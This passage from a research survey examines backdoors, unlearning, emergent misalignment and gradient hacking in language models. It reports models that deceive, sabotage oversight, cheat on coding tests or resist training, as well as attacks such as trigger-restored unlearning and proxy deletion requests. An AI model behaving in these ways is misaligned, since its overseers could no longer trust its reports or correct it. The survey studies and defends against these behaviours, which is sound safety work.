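Li and Kim also retested CROW, the defense that lowered MMLU scores by up to 12 points in Das and colleagues' experiments. CROW's original code trains adapters with a step size at least five times as large as usual. With an ordinary step size, CROW was much less effective, and plain fine-tuning with the large step size also removed much of the backdoor. If Das and colleagues kept the original settings, some of the damage they measured may have come from the step size.

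### Why some studies point to heads and others to MLP layers

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Attribution* that ablating about 3% of a model's attention heads can reduce attack success by more than 90%, which seems to contradict Li and Kim. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that disrupting single heads in critical layers lowered attack success by 38–60%.

The results conflict partly because the experiments change different things. Undoing an update shows where training stored something new, while ablating or patching a head shows what the behavior depends on when the model runs. An unmodified head can carry the trigger's signal to a modified MLP layer, so ablating that head stops the backdoor even though restoring its original weights does nothing. The trigger in Gaperon works roughly this way, with heads assembling the phrase and an MLP layer producing the French. Lasnier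 and colleagues patched individual heads but not individual MLP layers, so their results can't show how much the MLP layers contribute.

The measured effect of ablation also depends on what counts as a successful attack. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeats Yu and colleagues' experiments with a backdoor that makes the model answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" when a prompt contains "Current Year: 2024." In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ablating 32 heads, about 3% of the total, reduced the exact phrase from nearly 100% of answers to 65%. The original paper reported a similar 70% for this backdoor, so the reduction of more than 90% doesn't hold for every backdoor. Many of the remaining answers began "We are sorry" instead, and when the author counted all refusals, attack success was still about 99%.

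This fits Li and Kim's account well. In the same model, with a nearly identical trigger that also produced refusals, their edit to the MLP layers lowered attack success from 63% to 8%. The two tests may count refusals differently, but the gap is large.

The post also reports how ablating heads affected ordinary answers, as judged by another language model. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating two heads worsened answers to prompts without the trigger, but the backdoor weakened only after four were ablated. The model also began refusing harmless requests. In Llama, ablating 32 heads harmed ordinary answers and barely affected the backdoor. In both models, no number of ablated heads gave a useful repair without harming ordinary answers. To a defender who can only ablate heads, the backdoor looks entangled with ordinary capabilities, but the post doesn't compare the damage with that from ablating the same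 number of random heads. Some of the damage may come from setting heads to zero, which can disrupt a model regardless of what those heads do.

The LLaMA result doesn't hold for every model. In Mistral-7B, Li and Kim couldn't remove most of an insult backdoor through the MLP layers alone. They had access only to an adapter and cleared 40% of its MLP channels. Attack success fell from 100% to 53% when they also cleared two attention heads, to 23% with four and to 8% with eight.

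Behavior and training history could explain some of the remaining differences. Switching to French uses an ability that Gaperon developed throughout pretraining, while a fixed insult is a new response that the model must learn in a short fine-tuning run. No experiment here compares these two kinds of backdoor using the same model and method.

### Pruning attention heads as a defense

A defender can also fine-prune attention heads by deleting those the model hardly uses on ordinary inputs. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested this on an older language model, BERT, trained to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were a particular sentence structure and a particular writing style, both harder to spot than a rare word. Most of the six pruning methods removed the heads that seemed least important on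 clean data, stopping if accuracy fell below 85%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model again.

Their measure of attack success is the share of negative reviews with the trigger that the model calls positive.

| Repair | Sentence structure: attack success / accuracy | Writing style: attack success / accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 41.7% / 91.9% | 35.4% / 92.3% |
| Fine-tuning with larger steps | 33.4% / 91.5% | 28.2% / 91.3% |
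| PURE, an earlier head-pruning method | 34.5% / 91.6% | 29.5% / 91.7% |
| Most effective new pruning method | 31.7% / 91.6% | 28.1% / 92.8% |

Pruning barely reduced accuracy, but fine-tuning with larger steps removed almost as much of the backdoor. If the triggers use heads that the model needs for ordinary text, as in Gaperon, these methods will reach those heads late or never. The tables don't include a clean model, which would also misclassify some reviews rewritten this heavily, so part of the remaining 28–32% may not come from the backdoor.

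*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) retrains suspicious heads to behave more like safe ones instead of deleting them, and reports that this eliminates the backdoor while preserving performance.

### An emotion backdoor that survived clean training

Sharing can also occur between separately trained parts of a system. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) studied a speech model made of an audio encoder, a small language model and a connector between them. The model transcribes recordings and identifies the speaker's gender, age and emotion. In separate attacks, the click of a typewriter key made the model output a fixed sentence, call the speaker female, give the age as 25 or label the emotion as anger. Each attack worked on 94–99% of recordings with the click.

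The researchers then kept the poisoned encoder fixed and trained the other two parts on clean data, as a developer might do after downloading an encoder. The attacks on transcription, gender and age failed, with a 0% success rate for transcription. The emotion attack still worked on 63.5% of triggered recordings. Accuracy on clean recordings was 67.4%, slightly higher than in the fully poisoned system, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

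Fortier and colleagues suggest that the emotion backdoor survived because its false label remained plausible. A recording labeled as fear can also sound angry, and even the clean system identified the emotion correctly only 61% of the time, so clean training contradicts the false label less clearly than it contradicts a completely wrong transcript. The activations fit this explanation, since after the connector the click still shifted the representation of a recording in the emotion task (cosine of 0.93 with the unaltered recording) but made almost no difference in the other tasks.

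The age attack does not fit this hypothesis well. The clean system's age estimates were off by about five years on average, so 25 should have been a plausible answer for many young adults, yet that backdoor disappeared. The amount of clean training may also have mattered. The emotion data consisted of 91 actors reading the same 12 sentences, a much smaller and more repetitive set than the 360 hours of audiobooks used for transcription.

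The result is clearer evidence of persistence than of entanglement, because the repair never changed the encoder. Training the encoder on clean data while keeping one of the other poisoned parts fixed reduced the emotion attack's success rate to 17–19%. Accuracy was 69.2% with the poisoned connector fixed, but only 53.1% with the poisoned language model fixed. A developer who can retrain the encoder may therefore be able to remove most of this backdoor without losing accuracy on emotions.

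## Unlearning harmful knowledge that overlaps useful knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is harder to remove cleanly than a backdoor, which an owner can delete without losing anything useful if the edit spares the rest of the model. The biology that would help someone make a weapon also helps a vaccine researcher, and a language model learns both uses from much the same texts. Experiments on unlearning such knowledge give the most direct evidence that shared representations make removal more damaging. They also suggest that the least damaging methods mostly suppress the knowledge rather than remove it, and that developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping hazardous knowledge in separate weights from the start.

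### The unlearning objective

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set stands in for everything it should keep. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, write the standard objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_f(\theta) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as it gets worse at the retain set. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the retain loss counts. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent maximizes the ordinary training loss on the forget set. NPO (negative preference optimization) uses a milder version that is less likely to severely damage the model. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations for forget texts toward a random direction while keeping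 those for retain texts close to their original values.

The objective works badly when the forget and retain sets rely on the same representations. Suppose the two gradients have length 1 and a negative cosine $r$. By the first-order rule, a step lowers the forget loss only if $\gamma$ is below $1/|r|$, and lowers the retain loss only if $\gamma$ is above $|r|$. At a cosine of −0.8, any weight between 0.8 and 1.25 lowers both losses. At −0.99, the weight must be between 0.99 and 1.01, and progress within that range is very slow. Outside the range, a step lowers one loss and raises the other.

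The retain term also protects only the knowledge that the retain set covers. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) points out that a complete retain set is often unavailable because of storage, privacy or access limits. It approximates one with general text and harmless texts close to the topic to be forgotten, which leaves knowledge missing from both unprotected.

Unlearning harms some useful knowledge more than the rest. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that a model's answers changed most on retain examples whose representations were closest to the forget set. Average scores can miss this. According to *RA$^2$* (2026), an unlearned model can keep its MMLU score and still fail a harmless task when the prompt mentions something close to the forgotten topic. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes auditing a forget set before unlearning to predict which other knowledge unlearning will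 harm.

Some of the damage from unlearning has nothing to do with entanglement. *Confess What You Know* (2026) divided a forget set into text the model had memorized and text it had never seen, then used the first-order rule to estimate how much each part raised the retain loss. Under gradient ascent, the never-seen text accounted for most of the increase. Trying to remove knowledge the model never had therefore reduces its utility with no benefit.

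Links among the facts to be forgotten can help removal. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly each fact in a forget set was connected to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts best, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent, those facts were slightly less likely than others to survive (−0.14 to −0.25), perhaps because each step to remove a connected fact damaged them again. Another method, WHP, weakened the original link between connectedness and recall but didn't reverse it.

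### Overlap in meaning and overlap in representation

Hazardous and useful knowledge can overlap in meaning. Knowing how a pathogen spreads is useful for both medicine and weapons, so a model that loses this knowledge gets worse at medicine however it stores the facts. Unrelated facts can also overlap in representation if a model happens to store them along similar directions, so removing one can damage the other. This damage is avoidable in principle, because a differently trained model might store the facts separately.

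*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of overlap in meaning. The researchers trained a small language model on English Wikipedia without its biology articles. It predicted general articles better than a model trained on everything, since it spent more of its training on them, but it was worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Because the model never learned from the biology articles, its worse predictions in those fields can't be damage from deleting knowledge after training.

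Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, found a similar pattern when they removed hazardous biology from three large models. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the fall in the score. In one model, RMU lowered the score on those subjects to about the same level as their method did (60.4%, compared with 59.8%). Overlap in meaning doesn't explain as well why the remaining subjects also lost 1.2–2.8 points.

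### A controlled test of entanglement

Researchers had long assumed that entangled knowledge is harder to unlearn, but earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method and never the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and trained six versions of a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. The versions differed in how much of their training used selective gradient masking (SGTM), from 0% to 100%. During SGTM, biology articles change only a few designated weights, and the model trains on a sample of the other articles with those weights switched off. More SGTM training moved the representations of biology and other topics further apart, as confirmed by three measures.

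The researchers then unlearned biology with three methods, none of which used information about which weights were special, and compared the damage to retained topics at the same increase in biology loss. With a weighted form of gradient ascent and with RMU, the most disentangled models suffered about a quarter as much damage as the most entangled one. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the most entangled model suffered only 1.3 times as much damage as the most disentangled ones, and the error ranges overlapped. For topics close to biology, results were similar with gradient ascent but unclear with RMU.

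This is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, but it isn't quite conclusive. SGTM also concentrates biology knowledge in a few components, which may by itself make that knowledge easier to remove.

The choice of method mattered far more than the choice of model. RMU affected the retained topics about a hundredth as much as the third method did, even in entangled models. Removal need only do as much damage as the least damaging edit available, so an owner who cared only about the output could unlearn biology in any of the six models with little damage to the retained topics. But RMU's removal is shallow. In a model of the same size and type, Shilov and colleagues undid it by fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology, whereas a model trained without biology or related topics needed 92 million to reach the same level.

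### The Proxy Unlearning Attack

Overlap also allows someone to damage knowledge on purpose. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, consider a provider that deletes entities, such as people or brands, from its model on request. An attacker wants the model to lose knowledge that they can't ask the provider to delete, such as knowledge of a demographic group. The attacker instead requests the deletion of permitted entities whose activations closely resemble the target's. The provider carries out this legitimate request correctly, but the model's knowledge of the target degrades too. Li and colleagues call this the Proxy Unlearning Attack.

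They tested it on two models with a pool of 100,000 removable entities. The targets came from general facts, medical terms and demographic groups. The models answered three questions about each entity, such as "What is Australia?", and another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results averaged over the three groups of targets and two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO.

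| Entities | Llama-3.1-8B: before / after deletion / after repair | Qwen2.5-7B: before / after deletion / after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets (never requested) | 0.84 / 0.42 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.65 / 0.81 |
| Requested entities | 0.81 / 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.82 / 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Unrelated entities | 0.75 / 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.66 / 0.68 |

Llama lost as much knowledge of the targets as of the entities that the provider had meant to delete. Many of its wrong answers were fluent. For example, it described Australia as a science fiction film and "child" as a web framework.

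Across both models, the chosen requests lowered the targets by an average of 0.33 and unrelated entities by 0.08, while random requests of the same size lowered them by 0.05 and 0.03. Li and colleagues attribute the loss among unrelated entities to the unlearning method itself, but the same methods caused only about a third as much of that loss with random requests. The chosen requests probably disturb the model more in general. This disturbance may also account for part of the damage to the targets, because the researchers matched the requests by size and not by how thoroughly the model forgot the requested entities. The attack was still selective, since the targets lost about four times as much as unrelated entities, compared with about twice as much under random requests.

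Gentler unlearning protects the targets but also spares the requested entities. When the number of gradient ascent passes on Llama increased from one to eight, the targets' loss rose from 0.07 to 0.86 and the requested entities' loss rose from 0.03 to 0.80.

What the paired entities share is less clear. Their names had little spelling in common, but their meanings were moderately similar, averaging 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical, so overlap in meaning may be a factor. In a sample of 30 pairs involving demographic groups, the model's activations for the two names were almost identical when the names appeared alone. When the names appeared in questions, the similarity was only 0.26, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs.

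The proposed repair trains the model to give its old answers about the targets while it keeps forgetting the requested entities. It also pushes the activations of the two groups apart and removes any part of the recovery gradient that would revive the requested entities. In Llama, this restored about 85% of what the targets had lost but also brought back about 39% of what the provider had deleted. The constraints helped in one test, where recovery raised the score for the requested entities to 0.58 without them and 0.37 with the full repair. In Qwen, the repair revived very little, but the original deletion had also been weak. The provider also has to list the entities it wants to protect in advance and keep reference answers for them.

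The attack shows that people can find and exploit overlap, sometimes by examining only a related model from the same family. It doesn't show that they can create overlap at will, because the similar pairs already existed and the attacker had to search for them. The search found partners for 273 medical terms when there were 10,000 removable entities, and for 1,069 when there were 100,000. Protecting a particular piece of harmful knowledge is a different task, because someone would have to tie it to representations that the owner needs.

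### What unlearning changes inside a small network

Researchers can't directly see whether a language model still has the knowledge behind a silenced answer. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks small enough to inspect directly. Each network learned a logical rule, for example that the answer is yes if all four variables in at least one of four groups are true. Each group stands for a concept, and the first-layer weights show which neurons encode it.

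The researchers used three methods to make the networks forget one group. The first was gradient ascent. The second trained a copy to recognize the group better, then subtracted the resulting weight change (a "task vector") from the original weights. The third, distillation, trained a student network on the original's answers to data without the group. They chose settings that stopped the network from recognizing the target group but not the others, then fine-tuned it for up to 60 passes. The table gives the median number of passes before the network again recognized 80% of the target examples.

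| Method | Fine-tuned on the target group | On all groups | On other groups only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never did) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never did) |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never |

Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the direction of the weights that encode the forgotten group. The cosine distance from the original was at most 0.017, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Training on the other groups could therefore bring the forgotten one back, even when the groups had no variables in common. During recovery, the weights moved almost entirely along the same line as during unlearning. The networks had kept their other abilities because unlearning had removed so little.

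After distillation, the distance was about 1. This alone is weak evidence, because a new network could learn the same groups in different neurons and be just as distant. The failure to relearn is better evidence. But the effect may be too strong, since the student couldn't learn the target group even from data that included it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the student's new encoding had little room for another group.

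### Unlearning that fails on cue

If unlearning leaves the knowledge in place, someone who controls the process can leave a way to reach it. Shang and colleagues built models that pass the usual unlearning tests but give their old answers when a trigger appears. The researchers measured the models' knowledge of hazardous biology with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

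| Zephyr-7B model | WMDP-Bio: without trigger / with trigger | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 67.1% / 65.6% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 30.5% / 31.6% | 57.5% |
| RMU with backdoor | 31.6% / 58.1% | 54.0% |
| NPO | 22.8% / 26.5% | 48.0% |
| NPO with backdoor | 29.1% / 38.7% | 46.0% |

With RMU, the trigger restored most of the lost knowledge. It restored much less with NPO, which also lowered MMLU scores by more than 10 points with or without the backdoor.

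The backdoor depended on the trigger's position. Language models concentrate attention on the first few tokens of a text, called attention sinks, even when those tokens mean little. In a model that had memorized the Harry Potter books, placing the trigger at the start of the prompt raised a score for verbatim recall from 0 to 91, while placing it in the middle or at the end left the score below 3.

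A defender has no obvious need to disable attention sinks to remove the backdoor. Disabling them outright could do wide damage, because they are a general feature of how these models process text. But the model's tendency to attend to early tokens is separate from its learned response to one particular trigger there, and training might remove the response without changing the tendency. Shang and colleagues report how well the backdoor works, but not how much utility would be lost by removing it, so its dependence on attention sinks is not yet evidence that it is entangled with useful capabilities.

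An owner who still has the original model can more simply repeat the unlearning with a trusted process. With plain RMU, that lowers MMLU by about 1 point. Someone who runs the model could also put fixed text before every prompt, so that a trigger never comes first. This might fail if the backdoor tolerates small shifts in position, and it wouldn't stop anyone who downloads the weights from using the trigger. They could probably recover the knowledge by fine-tuning anyway, so the backdoor mainly saves them the training.

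### Filtering the training data

Developers who can choose how to train a model don't have to separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge afterward. The simplest approach is to leave hazardous texts out of the training data, but this requires a very accurate filter. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and it removed over 8% of the training data. Filtering also can't stop someone from putting the missing information in a prompt.

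In one set of Wikipedia experiments, a weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The strict filter removed more biology knowledge, some of which appears in medical articles, but did more damage to knowledge of the other three topics.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient routing trains a model on all the text but controls which weights each text can change. After training a model with SGTM, a 2025 version of this method, Shilov and colleagues deleted the weights designated for biology, which made up 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block. The resulting model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and its performance on related topics fell between theirs. It was as resistant to relearning as the strictly filtered model. On general topics, it performed slightly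 worse than an ordinary model, equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation.

Imperfect labels do less harm here than in filtering. Once some weights specialize in a topic, unlabeled texts on that topic tend to change the same weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. With up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the part of the model left after deletion had learned only as much from the unlabeled text as an ordinary model would learn from 0.5–2% of it.

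*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several topics and larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module of extra neurons for each hazardous topic, and the developer can delete any combination of modules. A model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Deleting them worked nearly as well as filtering the training data, and general performance was about the same as that of a model trained on all the data. GRAM also took one training run instead of five. When half of the labels were missing, it removed more hazardous knowledge than filtering did.

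GRAM matched data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind a comparable unfiltered model on the deleted topic, though they still predicted text about it better than small ones did. These results measure how well the models predict text, not what someone could do with them. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on GRAM, warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including data filtering, to separate cleanly.

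### Moving knowledge after training

SGTM and GRAM require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues adapted the approach to already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer. It then trains the model so that hazardous texts change only the new experts and general texts change only the old ones. Finally, it deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU.

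The researchers compared REX with nine unlearning methods, then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

| Model | WMDP-Bio: before / after fine-tuning | MMLU: before / after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.2% / 84.0% | 82.4% / 82.2% |
| RMU | 44.1% / 78.3% | 82.4% / 82.0% |
| REX | 32.4% / 42.8% | 77.2% / 78.7% |

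RMU did not lower MMLU scores, but ordinary fine-tuning undid nearly all of its unlearning. REX's unlearning lasted much better but lowered MMLU by 5.2 points. Deleting the new experts accounts for less than 3 of those points, and the earlier steps account for the rest. When REX was used to remove hacking knowledge, which overlaps less with the subjects in MMLU, it lowered the three models' MMLU scores by only 0.9–2.4 points.

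The comparison favors REX because its developers fine-tuned it with the new experts attached, so that those experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge, and deleted them afterward. An outsider who fine-tunes the public version doesn't have those experts and might restore more. Deleting the experts also accounted for less of the unlearning in some models. In Intern-S2, it lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the round of RMU lowered it further to 29.6%. Fine-tuning then raised the score to 55.0%.

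### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation doesn't require anyone to locate the knowledge. The model's owner suppresses it by ordinary unlearning, then trains a fresh model on the unlearned model's answers. The new model has its own weights, so it can learn the knowledge only from those answers, which should no longer reveal it. Kodama and colleagues' experiments with tiny networks support the idea only indirectly, because their student networks learned from the original network on filtered data, not from an unlearned one. The experiments also don't show how much ability a language model would lose.

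The main drawback is the computation required, since the new model has to relearn everything the owner wants to keep. Some of the unwanted knowledge might also reach the new model through the answers, as some entangled watermarks did, so the owner should test for that knowledge.

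## Entanglement that arises in training without an attacker

The overlap between hazardous and useful biology comes from ordinary training. Training may also accidentally tie other unwanted behavior to useful abilities, much as small autoencoders sometimes learn to represent two features as opposite directions. Researchers have found accidental ties between behaviors in language models, but brief retraining largely undid the best-studied one. More speculatively, a capable model could make its performance depend on its aims, so that training leaves those aims unchanged. The only evidence for this is arguments and results from a few toy networks.

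### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

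A model can therefore learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. The misalignment seems to come from what the data imply about the person writing the code. But the educational version didn't prevent misalignment in Nadaf's fine-tunes of a smaller model, where 4.5–8.0% of answers were misaligned after training on it, compared with 1.8–5.2% after training on insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics. To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million feature directions to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 directions whose activity rose most, added each to the model's activations, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment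 most strongly. The strongest responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona." Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced it.

One proposed explanation for why fine-tuning on bad advice causes broader misalignment is that the model learns many characters during pretraining, including reckless and malicious ones. Strengthening such a character lowers the fine-tuning loss because it makes bad advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. This may be hard to avoid in training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow behavior equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere.

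This ties one bad behavior to another, so an owner would lose nothing useful by removing both. A tie to a useful skill would matter more. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues came closer to that case with models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. These models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Cheating isn't a useful skill either, but an owner who rewards a model for passing tests might not notice that it has learned to cheat.

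### Deleting the persona

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same responses twice, once under instructions that called the speaker reckless and once under instructions that called the speaker careful. In each of four unrelated domains, Nadaf kept the four main directions, in a space of 5,120 dimensions, along which the activations differed between the two readings. The four sets of directions overlapped hundreds of times more than random sets would. When Nadaf added the shared directions to the original model, as many as 45% of its answers were misaligned, so the persona existed before the fine-tuning that normally brings it out.

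Nadaf then removed the directions at different points, with these results:

| Where the persona directions were removed | Broad misalignment | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% (random directions removed) |
| Weight gradient, throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% (nothing removed) |
| Activations, after fine-tuning | 36% lower than before | 2% higher than before (random directions removed) |

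Removing the directions from the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment completely. It also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf counts this as a lost capability, but the behavior was giving reckless advice. The score also comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it had to fall when alignment improved. Answers became more coherent, but Nadaf ran no general capability test on this model, so the effect on utility is unknown.

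A different intervention gives better evidence that misalignment is entangled with an ability an owner might want. Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along eight directions that misaligned models had in common. This modestly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 for random directions. But the model's score for portraying a capable villain on request, an ability a novelist might want, fell from 9.3 to 3.5, while restricting random directions left it at about 9.6. Nadaf tried only one strength, so a milder restriction might reduce misalignment with less damage to that ability.

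Once the model was misaligned, none of the three weight edits Nadaf tried helped. In the most informative one, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weights that write to the residual stream, then added the persona back to the activations in increasing doses. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. However, all three edits targeted the same set of weight directions, which overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance. The failures are therefore better evidence about where Nadaf edited than about how much utility the model would lose from a well-placed edit.

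### Retraining a misaligned model

Retraining worked much better in GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took the model they had misaligned with insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Both datasets consist of useful tasks done properly, so there is little reason to expect the retrained model to be much less useful. The accidental link between learning to write insecure code and becoming broadly misaligned was evidently weak enough for a very small amount of retraining to undo.

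After longer retraining, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that training on an unrelated topic mainly suppresses the spread of misaligned behavior and leaves more of the original insecure-code training in place. Some misaligned behaviors also hadn't fully returned to their starting levels after 180 training steps.

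A model with a low misalignment score can still misbehave when its prompt contains a trigger. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that after common interventions, emergent misalignment can remain but appear only in particular contexts. One of Nadaf's edited models likewise shifted toward misaligned answers when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. An owner who retrains a misaligned model should therefore also test it on prompts that resemble the bad training data.

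Training against the persona more directly can backfire. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a 7B model, in which steering the activations away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the steering pushed the persona below its normal level, and that training compensated. In other studies that Nadaf reviews, the model learned alternative directions when researchers penalized the persona, or the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data.

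### The cost of fixing ordinary failures

Emergent misalignment starts with deliberately bad data, but ordinary training also produces faults that nobody chose, such as flattering users or inventing facts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to fix ten such faults in open models with 2–7 billion parameters. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

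The top method for each fault improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8–4.7 times as large. But the faults didn't disappear. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, the full system closed only about 23–29% of the gap to a perfect score in Chen and colleagues' comparisons. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score on general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school math (GSM8K) or following explicit instructions (IFEval).

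General knowledge stayed level or improved after training against eight of the ten faults, and math did after seven. The largest drop in math was 10 points, after training against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, including by 9.5–12 points after training against prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and hallucination.

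Each drop in instruction-following was small enough to be chance, because the test used only 200 prompts and could miss a loss of up to about 11–13 points. But all ten scores fell, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the fixes had no effect and the results were independent. The results aren't independent, since every test used the same prompts and several faults shared a model, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation.

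That drop could come from entanglement. For example, a model that learns to ignore instructions hidden in a document may also become worse at following legitimate ones. This explanation fits hallucination less well, because the fix there teaches the model to stick to its source. Short, narrow training can also damage instruction-following regardless of the fault it targets. Training the same models for as long on neutral data would show how much of the drop this causes. The agents also had no reason to make the drop smaller once a method passed the capability check. The measured drops are therefore upper bounds on the drop needed to reduce these faults by this much. Removing the faults completely might require a larger one.

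Chen and colleagues also tried a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score on an audit of all ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after full training. Because fixing one fault can worsen another, they rejected any solution that made another fault significantly worse. This result makes strong entanglement of these faults look unlikely, although the audit measured behavior, not general ability.

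### Could a model protect its own aims?

Researchers can measure emergent misalignment in working language models and reverse it. Gradient hacking, the idea that a model could influence its own gradients to control how training changes it, has much weaker support. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues raised it in a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and Hubinger developed it in the post *Gradient hacking* (2019). They imagine a model that has its own aim and behaves well during training only because this serves that aim.

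In the original example, the model checks whether its aim still meets some condition and performs very badly if it doesn't. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight while the others stay fixed, so any change to the aim alone would appear to ruin performance, and training would leave the aim unchanged. Hubinger notes that the check must never make the model fail, because training would then probably remove the check. If the scheme worked, the aim would be entangled with everything the model can do, at least for a defender who relies on gradient training.

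The argument requires a model that represents its aim in a form it can check, knows roughly how training works, and can make its performance depend on the result of that check. The mechanism that creates this dependence, the guard, must also survive training.

Hubinger thinks a model can easily get the knowledge it needs for gradient hacking, because training on internet text will expose it to material about machine learning. Controlling its own computation is harder for the model. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that a model may have no access to its own weights. Hubinger replies that it doesn't need to edit them, because how it computes its answers already affects the loss. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) considers gradient hacking highly unlikely in models that can't yet reason at length without writing their reasoning down.

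### Why training also acts on the guard

The main objection is that gradient descent changes every weight that contributes to the loss, including the guard's. Suppose the model fails only once its aim passes some threshold. The failure doesn't affect the gradient before that point, so training moves the aim toward the threshold as if the guard weren't there. A step of ordinary size then crosses the threshold, and performance drops. The next update weakens whatever contributed to the drop, including the part that detects the change and its connections to the output.

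A guard that responds gradually has a different problem. Let $a$ be the distance that the aim has moved, $g$ the rate at which moving it would improve performance, and $c$ the strength of the guard. A simple loss is

$$L = L_0 - ga + ca^2.$$

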